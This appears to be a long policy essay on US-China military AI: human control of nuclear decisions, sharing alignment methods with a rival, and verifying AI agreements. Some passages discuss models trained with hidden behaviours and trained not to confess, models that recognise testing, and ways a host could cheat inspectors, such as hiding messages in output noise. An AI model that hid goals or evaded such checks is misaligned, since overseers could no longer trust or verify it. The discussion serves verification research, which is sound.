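China has published no comparable military directive, so outsiders must rely on its diplomatic papers. In a 2021 position paper, China urged states to keep weapons under human control. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they had five features, including that people could neither control them during a mission nor switch them off. Breaking Defense points out that this narrow definition lets China support a ban that would exempt the vast majority of systems any military might want. In 2023, the United States and 163 other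 countries supported a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained.

Chinese specialists worry about opaque AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts concerned about untrustworthy systems, poor data and inadequate testing. Articles like these don't show what the army requires before it fields a system, and outsiders can't easily judge the systems themselves, as Kania (2020) found when she reviewed China's progress in autonomous weapons.

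The stated positions of the United States and China are closest on nuclear weapons. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) says that the United States declared in 2022 that people must take part in all critical decisions about nuclear use. It suggests that China hesitated to make a joint commitment partly because doing so would look like agreeing to something the United States had already decided. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that a White House statement and an official Chinese summary both recorded the agreement.

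### What the leaders said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that SI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". This second promise is much narrower and would leave out most decisions about individual targets.

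The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two men. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement Bessent described.

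Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Even if both sides honored it, it would require only that a person be involved, and an officer who approves whatever the system recommends would meet that requirement whether or not he understands the recommendation.

The two governments also lack a shared vocabulary. American and Chinese experts have tried to write a glossary of AI terms, but according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), they had not finished it by October 2025. The Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a phrase the American side didn't use.

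### Which side is more cautious

The United States has published detailed requirements for testing and reviewing military AI, while China has published mainly general principles. This does not show that American forces use AI more cautiously, because China may have strict rules that it keeps secret, and the United States can grant exceptions to its own rules.

American practice is better documented than Chinese practice, and it doesn't look especially cautious. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that the United States has used AI to speed up targeting in its war against Iran. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a September hearing in Washington where critics said people might be unable to check targets quickly enough. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has no similar record to judge.

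The 2022 CNAS piece drew on conversations with retired Chinese military leaders about the risks of AI, and concluded that the United States and China did not trust each other on the issue. An American planner who assumes that China will field anything that works, or a Chinese planner who assumes the same of the United States, has little evidence for that assumption.

### A false alarm, step by step

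A warning of a nuclear attack is the most dangerous output to accept without question. In November 1979 screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers could check the evidence without an explanation of the computer's output. They contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and realised within minutes that the alarm was false.

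This example uses made-up numbers to show what happens if only one state can do this. During a naval standoff, two nuclear-armed states each put the chance of an attack that night at 1 per cent. Both have warning systems that detect 99 per cent of real attacks and raise a false alarm on 2 per cent of quiet nights.

Officers in the careful state can see which readings set off an alarm and compare them with those from a separate radar. This check confirms 95 per cent of real attacks, but it also wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false alarms. Officers in the fast state see only the alarm. Either state puts its nuclear forces on high alert if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent.

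| What officers know | Chance of attack if it began at 1% | If it began at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 33% | 85% |
| Alarm, and the check confirms it | 83% | 98% |
| Alarm, but the check contradicts it | 3% | 23% |

Suppose sunlight reflecting off clouds sets off a false alarm in each state. The careful state checks the radar, finds nothing and lowers its estimate to 3 per cent. The fast state's estimate stays at 33 per cent, so it disperses its mobile missiles and sends submarines to sea.

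The careful state's satellites then detect those movements. Interpretability doesn't help much here, because the movements are real. The careful state's officers can't tell whether the rival is frightened or preparing to attack, so they raise their starting estimate from 1 to 10 per cent. If another false alarm follows, the estimate is 23 per cent even after the check contradicts the alarm, and the careful state goes on high alert too. The fast state will probably take this as proof that its original alarm was right.

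The careful state could tell its rival that no attack is under way. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But a government that can't examine its own alarm would have to take its rival's word during a crisis.

Keeping a person in charge of the launch doesn't solve this problem, because a president could make the final decision while relying entirely on an assessment that nobody can question. The Modern War Institute essay cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who says it is unclear whether promises to keep humans "in the loop" cover the assessment of early warnings. The publication China-US Focus warns that a fast, AI-driven battlefield could "seduce" commanders into turning an isolated incident into a wider conflict.

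### Whether the careful side drops its rules

The pressure to drop the check comes mainly from lack of time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but one from a submarine near the coast may take ten minutes or less. If the check takes six minutes and the leaders need five to decide, they may have to skip it. Critics would also point out that the check wrongly contradicts one in 20 alarms about real attacks.

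According to the Modern War Institute essay, Russia has reportedly kept a partly automatic Soviet system for retaliating if its leaders are cut off, and some American analysts have already recommended an AI version for the United States. Khlaaf and West argue that talk of a race with China is already weakening safety standards for American military AI.

They also give the nuclear arms race as an example of a race that didn't destroy such standards. During it, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target far below that. But he was writing about power stations, which don't have to react before an enemy does.

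Dropping the check would be costly. Suppose the standoff lasts 30 nights with no real attack, and ignore the way each side's alert frightens the other:

| Which states check their alarms | Chance that a false alarm puts at least one state on high alert |
|---|---|
| Both | 11% |
| Only the careful state | 49% |
| Neither | 70% |

If the careful state gives up its check, the risk rises from 49 to 70 per cent. If the fast state adopts a check, the risk falls to 11 per cent. The careful state therefore gains more safety from improving its rival's warning system than from maintaining its own, although it needs to do both.

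A state can make it easier to be cautious by ensuring that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. It then doesn't have to respond within minutes and has time to check first. The Modern War Institute essay discusses whether AI could remove this protection by finding submarines and mobile missiles, but predicts that AI would help the hiding side as well as the searching side.

A ship's captain facing a swarm of drones can't wait for the AI to explain each target before the ship's defences fire. A careful force that required this would probably abandon the rule in its first serious battle. It would do better to test those defences thoroughly beforehand, limit where and when they can fire, and reserve its strictest requirements for explanation for nuclear warnings and strikes that could start a wider war.

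## Deciding whether to share safety methods with a rival

In the false-alarm example, the careful state gained more safety from improving its rival's warning system than from keeping its own checks. The same may be true of AI more widely, because a disaster caused by a careless rival can harm everyone. A state that is ahead in alignment can publish its methods, share them privately, trade them for restraint by the rival, or keep them secret. Sharing could make the rival's AI safer and shrink the saviour premium, but it could also make the rival stronger or bolder.

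### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice during the Cold War over whether to help the Soviet Union guard its nuclear weapons. The main device was the permissive action link, a coded lock inside a weapon that blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. Early codes were only a few digits long. Later locks had longer codes, could disable the weapon after several wrong guesses, and sat so deep inside that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass them.

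Other devices guard against accidents. A "strong link" is a switch that keeps electricity from the detonators unless it receives a particular pattern of signals. A "weak link" is a part that the firing circuit needs but that fails early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the heat can damage the strong link.

President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it. The early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it is hard to say how much American hints influenced them.

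The United States was more guarded with China and Pakistan. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration had refused to share the locks with China because they might reveal too much about American weapons. The Bush administration had the same worry about Pakistan. It spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. Pakistani officials, for their part, worried that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch".

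American officials helped France with its nuclear weapons without handing over designs. French scientists described their work, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. Richard Ullman revealed this "negative guidance" in 1989.

### Why some devices were easier to share

In "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that rivals' mutual fear of accidents isn't enough to make them share safety methods, and that much depends on how complex the technology is. An engineer can grasp the idea of a coded switch from a short description and build one without help. Later devices were part of the weapon's design, so explaining them meant revealing how the weapon worked. Engineers also pass on much of the necessary skill by working side by side, which requires trust that takes years to build.

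American and Russian scientists had some of that trust by the 1990s. In 1988 they measured nuclear tests at each other's sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, and from 1994 they worked together on protecting warheads and nuclear material. Exchanges with China started from a weaker position. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China was a latecomer to civil nuclear safety and security and eager to learn. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons scientists began in 1994 and ended in 1999, after a congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs.

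The two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. Experts from both still met there in July 2026, but according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has derailed official cooperation.

Complexity is probably only part of the explanation. Fear of spying could explain much of the caution towards China, and legal limits could explain some of the caution towards Pakistan, which never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There are too few cases to separate these causes cleanly, but the history suggests that scientists should build working relationships before a crisis makes them necessary.

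### Which methods would make a rival stronger

Some interpretability methods are easy to share. A researcher can explain in a few pages how to find features in a model, and American companies have published the method. Helping a rival apply it to a huge new model is harder, because that takes experienced engineers who might have to work inside the rival's laboratory. The methods that are easiest to share are therefore often ones the rival already has.

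The parallel fails in one important respect, because engineers who can see why a model fails may be able to make it work better, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a piece of text and copy what came next. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on this behaviour to design a faster type of language model.

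Alignment methods can have a larger effect on performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. Bucknall and colleagues give this as an example of a safety method that also improves performance.

The table gives rough judgements about what a rival might gain from different methods.

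| What the leader shares | Likely gain in the rival's capability | Other danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for hidden goals or cheating | Small | The rival may train its models to pass the tests |
| Methods for finding features | Small, since many are public | Examples may reveal details of the leader's models |
| Methods for tracing circuits | Moderate, if engineers use them to repair ordinary mistakes | The rival may need close help to use them |
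| Training methods that make models more obedient | Large | The models may also obey harmful orders better |
| A list of faults in the leader's own models | Small | The rival may exploit the faults |

Even a small gain in the rival's capability could deter a hostile leader from sharing a safety method. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The rival has a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it does. The total risk of disaster is 14 per cent. Sharing the method would halve the rival's risk to 15 per cent, but would also improve its chance of winning.

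If the leader cared only about avoiding disaster, it would gain from sharing as long as the rival's chance of winning stayed below 80 per cent. That limit falls to about 23 per cent with an enmity of 0.5 and about 20.4 per cent with an enmity of 0.9. At 0.9, almost any boost to the rival's capability would make the leader refuse. A government may therefore refuse to share a method that would make the world much safer.

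### What American and Chinese researchers could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, reveal secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. They consider how these risks apply to four areas of work:

- Verification methods check claims that a developer has already made, such as how much computing power it used. They usually add little to capability, but developing them could reveal details of chips or data centres.
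- Shared protocols might include a common definition of an AI incident or rules for reporting one. They mostly write down what both sides already know.
- Shared infrastructure includes computers and software for safety research, which a participant could use for other purposes.
- Evaluations of dangerous abilities may require secret knowledge, for example about biological weapons.

According to the paper, rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. It doesn't rank interpretability or measure the benefits of cooperation. By its four tests, joint research on small public models would be fairly safe, but joint research on either side's best unreleased model would not be, because the other side's researchers would learn too much about it.

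Even in verification work, a participant could cheat by hiding a backdoor in a joint tool and using it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. There is a precedent in encryption. The United States chose its current encryption standard in 2000 through a public competition in which experts tried to break one another's designs, and a Belgian entry won. By contrast, American officials later had to withdraw a method for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it.

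American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Such collaboration can speed up AI everywhere. In 2015, for example, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, a design that made it much easier to train networks with many layers.

### When safer technology increases the danger

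The main objection to sharing is risk compensation. Suppose a state deploys a system five times, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster each time, so its chance of at least one disaster is 67 per cent. A rival then gives it a safety method that cuts the risk per deployment to 10 per cent.

| Number of deployments at 10% risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 11 | 69% |
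| 15 | 79% |

The method helps if the state's behaviour stays the same, but total risk rises if the state slightly more than doubles its deployments. A smaller increase would undo the benefit of a weaker method. If the method cut the risk only to 18 per cent, about 13 per cent more deployments would be enough. If it cut the risk to 2 per cent, the state would have to deploy about 11 times as often to undo the benefit.

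States can also respond by deploying a more powerful version. In the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, they may do this if they have been holding back from their riskiest technology. A state's knowledge grows over time, and it can deploy its most powerful version now, deploy a safer but weaker one, or wait. If it learns enough, it can deploy without any risk of disaster.

The next table shows the total risk for a leader and a laggard, calculated with the settings from one of the paper's examples. Where the states could settle into more than one pattern of behaviour, the table uses the safest one.

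| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Total risk with enmity 0.3 | Total risk with enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

At an enmity of 0.3 and a risk of 22 per cent, both states are too worried to deploy, and the leader often masters the technology before anyone deploys it. If the risk is cut to 16 per cent, both deploy their most powerful versions at once, so the total risk quadruples. Even a cut to 6 per cent leaves the total risk higher than it was at 22 per cent.

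At an enmity of 0.6, the states are already deploying at 22 per cent, so every improvement makes them safer. Safety research therefore starts to reduce total risk sooner when enmity is high. Friendlier rivals are still safer overall, but they start out more restrained and can give up more of that restraint as safety improves.

A race isn't necessary for safety work to backfire. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single developer that chooses how capable to make its AI:

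chance of survival = e^(−capability ÷ safety work)

value if it survives = capability + value of life without AI

The developer does best by setting capability to safety work minus the value of life without AI, or to zero if that is negative. If life without AI and safety work are both worth 1, it builds nothing and survives for certain. If safety work doubles to 2, it builds AI with a capability of 1, and its chance of survival falls to 61 per cent. If safety work doubles again to 4, that chance falls to 47 per cent.

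These results depend on the formula, and the essay leaves open how large the effect is for AI. One reader replied that developers currently show little restraint, so safety work can't reduce it much. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a tool for modelling the safety-performance trade-off, likewise predicts less compensation when companies already work close to the limit of what they can build. The short pauses of 2026 suggest that the leading companies still show little restraint. Armed forces may show more, since they have been slower to give up human control of weapons.

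Sharing a partly effective safety method could be most dangerous just after two governments have agreed to slow down, because each might decide that the method had removed the reason for the agreement. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share a method until it greatly reduces the risk, or work on making a less powerful version of the AI safer so that states choose that version instead.

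Sharing methods for finding flaws is different from sharing methods for fixing them, because a rival that finds a flaw has a reason to wait. A reader who replied to *Notes on risk compensation* also argues that much safety work gives developers a shared understanding of the risks. That helps because the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to press ahead. But a tool that misses flaws could lead a rival to underestimate the danger, so the leader should say how often the tool fails.

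### Trading technology for restraint

The leader could demand something in return for its technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful AI and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they don't divert it to weapons.

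Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The laggard saves the cost of research and avoids mistakes the leader already made. The leader no longer has to worry about losing the race or about accidents in the laggard's laboratories. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

Paying the laggard to stop racing may not work, because the laggard would fall further behind each year. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was ten discoveries ahead, when the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up. The laggard would foresee this and return to the race when the gap was nine. The leader would foresee that and stop paying at eight, and so on, until neither side would accept the deal at all. A single large payment fails too, since the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology keeps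 the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise.

When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather not share. Making defeat less damaging doesn't help, because the leader then has less reason to share in return for safety from competition. Nobody knows how many months of AI progress correspond to a "discovery", so the model can't show whether the American lead over China is the right size.

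Stafford and Trager compare their bargain with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that would mainly have stopped other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons objected, and the final version promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Several of these countries could have built a bomb within about a decade, so the superpowers had reason to listen. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states, but there are only nine today.

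The treaty is imperfect evidence for the bargain. Some countries chose not to build a bomb because the United States promised to protect them, and some studies have found that civilian nuclear help makes countries more likely to seek one. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the system has done more harm than good.

The United States might offer older models and interpretability tools if China gave up AI systems that develop their successors without human researchers. The two countries would find it hard to agree on where ordinary AI-assisted research ends and the banned research begins. China would also have to accept second place in the most important part of the race.

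Interpretability methods alone may not sustain such a trade. Once the leader has explained a method, it can't take the explanation back, so it can offer each method only once. The leader would have to keep providing something the laggard needed, such as new tools for each generation of models.

### How a bad choice would show

A government can decide separately for each safety method whether to share it. The table lists when each choice may make sense and what would indicate that it was a mistake.

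| Choice | When it makes sense | Sign of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The method finds flaws, adds little capability and works even when everyone knows it | The rival's models quickly become more capable but no safer |
| Share privately | Criminals could misuse the method, or wide publicity would spoil a test | The rival's models pass the shared tests but fail similar new ones |
| Trade for restraint | The rival needs regular help and can stop a clearly defined kind of work | The rival gathers staff and chips for the forbidden work, or the leader's deliveries become late or useless |
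| Keep | The method would greatly strengthen the rival or expose the leader's own weaknesses | The rival has an accident that the method would have prevented, or soon discovers the method itself |

These signs can mislead, because a rival's models may improve after the leader publishes a method for unrelated reasons. The leader should therefore record what it expects before sharing, including how soon the rival would probably find the method anyway. If the rival would need only three months, keeping the method secret gives the leader little advantage. If it would need three years, the leader gives up much more by sharing, but without the method the rival may also run dangerous systems for much longer.

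## Deciding how far to open systems to a rival's inspection

A state can share its safety methods and still leave its rival unsure which AI systems it runs and what they would do. It could remove that doubt by letting the rival inspect the systems, but inspectors who see enough to be sure may also learn how to copy or attack them.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the transparency-security trade-off the main obstacle to arms control. Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing to arm less. In 2016 the world spent 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals would always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors learned only whether a state was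 keeping its promise.

### How much inspection a deal can bear

In the model, one state might build a new weapon in secret while the other watches for signs of it. If we ignore the lower value of future gains, a deal deters cheating when:

value of the deal × [s + d × (1 − s)] ≥ s × gain from the weapon − cost of trying

Here s is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects an attempt. The left side is the loss a cheating state expects. The deal ends if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon becomes known, or if the rival detects the attempt first.

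Suppose the deal is worth 10, and an attempt to build the weapon costs 2 and has a 0.2 chance of success. If the weapon would bring a gain of 40, the rival has to detect at least half of all attempts in order to deter them. Its spies and satellites detect 30 per cent, so inspectors must detect at least another 20 per cent. But inspectors also learn other secrets, and if these are worth more than 12 to the rival, it will break the deal to exploit them.

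| Gain from the secret weapon | Detection needed | Result if each extra 10 points of detection reveals secrets worth 4 | Result if it reveals secrets worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | Deal without inspectors | Deal without inspectors |
| 40 | 50% | Deal with inspectors | No deal |
| 55 | 88% | No deal | No deal |

AI probably belongs near the bottom right of the table, because governments expect a large gain from winning and an inspector would need to see the same files a thief would want. Coe and Vaynman add that inspection has to be more intrusive when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, and AI is all three.

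Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the trade-off between transparency and security is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors could have proved that he had none, as an American-led team did after the invasion. But that team worked in an occupied country, so its success doesn't show that a government in power would allow so much access.

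### When one side has more to show

A state that understands its AI well can prove more about it to a rival. Suppose the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that the state's model has a hidden goal. Good interpretability tools would detect such a goal 90 per cent of the time and ordinary tests 50 per cent of the time, and both would wrongly flag 5 per cent of models without one. If the model passes, the rival's estimate falls to 4 per cent with the good tools and 18 per cent with the ordinary tests. A rival that insisted on less than 10 per cent would accept the assurance of a state with good tools and reject that of a state with only ordinary tests, even if neither state's model had a hidden goal.

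The first state has to reveal more to use this advantage. Its rival has little reason to trust a result without understanding the tools that produced it, so the state may have to share its best methods as well as a partial description of how its model works.

The state with the less interpretable AI could ask its rival's experts to examine its model, but they might come to understand the model better than its own engineers do. It might also refuse inspection simply to hide how little it understands the model. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". A rival could easily mistake such embarrassment for guilt, as the United States did with Iraq.

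When one state's AI is more interpretable than the other's, the two states would find it easier to agree on limits where both can prove compliance equally well, such as a cap on how many chips they use. Limits on a model's goals would favour the state with better interpretability tools.

### Checking that the inspected model is the one in use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an inspector's job into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that the declared models produced the outputs attributed to them, confirm that those models have the required properties, account for all the computing in known data centres, and make sure that there are no hidden ones. A state that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so if inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation in three parts and a 40 per cent chance in the fourth,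 their overall chance of catching it is 40 per cent.

The simplest fraud would be to show inspectors a harmless model and run a different one. To prevent this, inspectors can record a fingerprint of the approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. They can then rerun a random sample of the system's past work through the approved model to see whether it gives the same answers. If a state secretly used another model for one answer in 1,000, inspectors would have a 39 per cent chance of catching it by checking 500 answers and a 99 per cent chance by checking 5,000.

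Until recently, a cheating host could blame small mismatches in outputs on the hardware, because chips round numbers and add them in different orders. It could also hide messages in this apparent noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an inspector can predict the outputs exactly if the host records its hardware, its software and how many requests each chip handled at once. The method worked on four models of Nvidia chip.

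The host can also use cryptography to prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends such proofs to models with 70 billion weights, though Moonshot's Kimi K2 already had about a trillion in 2025. The proof covers a standardised rerun of the model and doesn't establish that the original run took place.

Neither technique reveals a model that the host never declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights inside a particular data centre, so that inspectors know where every copy is. A more speculative idea is to run one layer of the model only in a monitored centre. Inspectors would then know about any use of the model elsewhere, unless someone could rebuild the missing layer.

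### Checking that the method would find a forbidden trait

Nuclear inspectors had tools that both sides trusted. Under the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, they used a detector to distinguish types of missiles by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent, because interpretability methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

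In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, trained them not to confess and set an AI investigator to find those behaviours. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only asked the models questions. Some tools that worked well alone didn't help the investigator. Models that learned a behaviour from examples were harder to expose than models that learned it from documents describing it, so a state with something to hide would naturally train its models on examples.

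The success of plain questioning partly helps inspection, because an inspector who only asks questions doesn't need the model's weights. But it also means that a state with better interpretability tools may not yet be much more able to prove its innocence. Questioning is also the method most vulnerable to models that recognise when someone is testing them.

### Checking without taking secrets

A state could limit leaks by giving inspectors only a pass or fail result for each test. A thousand results contain at most 125 bytes of information, while a model with a trillion weights might take up a trillion bytes, so nobody could steal the weights this way. A few well-chosen tests could still reveal a valuable design choice. Inspectors who read the model's full answers could learn much more, and might use them to train a copy of the model.

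The inspectors also need to keep their tests secret, because a host that sees them in advance can train its model to pass them. Both sides therefore need a computer that neither controls alone, where the inspectors can run their tests on the host's model. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of chips that both sides guard, but list building them among the work still to do.

Inspectors also need to know that no data enters or leaves a data centre unrecorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the traffic on the main connection between a cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could later compare these fingerprints with what the host declared, without needing a processor that both sides trust.

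### Hardware that enforces or proves a limit

Inspectors can check some limits without looking inside a model. Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 400 trillion useful calculations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would need more than nine months to reach the limit. An inspector who knows that a site has had only 10,000 such chips for three months can conclude that the site hasn't broken the rule.

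Inspectors can check some of this from a distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a location test that measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted computer. A chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Power meters could show whether a data centre is doing more work than its owner admits.

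A more ambitious proposal, from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), is to seal a small guarantee processor in with each AI chip. It could attest to what the chip had done, or enforce a limit by blocking forbidden jobs. If two blocs didn't trust each other's designs, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors' outputs conflicted.

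A cheating party might still tamper with chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one finished device in 1,000. That would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only about a 10 per cent chance if only 100 were altered. Large-scale cheating would therefore be risky, but a thief may need only one altered chip to steal a model.

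Chips that can enforce rules also raise the fear Pakistan had about American nuclear locks, that the supplier could switch them off. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement. The system would also have to cover Chinese chips, because a guarantee built only into American chips would miss a growing share of Chinese computing. AsiaOne quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is trying to develop its own.

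Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip features and the external monitors until researchers make substantial progress. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could begin ordinary visits to data centres now, but these take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

A state can prove how many chips it has without understanding its AI, which is the great advantage of a limit on computing power. But complying with the limit doesn't show whether an AI is aligned, and governments would have to renegotiate it regularly because developers keep learning to do more with the same chips.

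### Open Skies

In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The offer, known as Open Skies, would have given both countries the same access, but the United States was already much easier to study than the Soviet Union.

The flights would therefore have taught the Americans much more. They would have identified targets for American bombers, which far outnumbered the Soviet ones that could reach America, and exposed the weakness that Khrushchev later hid during the missile gap. He dismissed the plan as espionage. Eisenhower said years later that he had been sure the Soviet Union would refuse, so the offer was at least partly propaganda.

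The Americans then photographed the Soviet Union without permission, flying U-2 spy planes over it from 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That August, film from a single American satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites by 1962. Each side could now count the other's missile silos without on-site inspections.

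Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 while similar talks led to agreements in 1972. In those agreements, both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

Satellites couldn't reliably follow missiles on mobile launchers, so the 1987 treaty needed inspectors. The United States first demanded access anywhere at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The negotiators settled for narrower access and sensors that revealed little more than whether a missile was of the banned type.

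The United States and China keep different parts of their AI work secret. The United States would give up more in an equal exchange of model weights, while China might give up more if both sides allowed equal access to laboratories and military bases. Each state will be tempted to propose that both sides open what it already shows, and to call the other's refusal suspicious.

### What could do the work of satellites

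An AI equivalent of the satellite would let each state check, without the other's permission, what the other's data centres are doing as well as how big they are. Coe and Vaynman's account of the years between the world wars suggests why checking their use matters. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but couldn't agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. A large data centre is as easy to see as a battleship, but its owner can switch it to another use more easily than the owner of an aircraft factory could.

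Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and therefore suitable for verification. This might be true of a separate government project on its own site, but the companies now closest to superintelligence also use much the same chips to serve hundreds of millions of customers.

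Outside observation could support a limit on the size or number of data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that sites become detectable at computing power equal to about 10,000 H100 chips, but the figure rests on a single analysis, and by its own account the paper hardly examines deliberate concealment. Such a limit resembles a ban on making nuclear fuel for bombs, because making the fuel requires a few large plants. A ban on retraining models for military use would be more like a ban on assembling the bombs, since a state could do that work quickly at any of its bases.

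Whistleblowers can reveal violations that satellites miss, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the methods that need the least preparation. If 500 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if only 20 people know. Such programmes would probably work better in a country where employees have less to fear from their government, which would make the two sides unequally open in another way.

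### Three ways to begin

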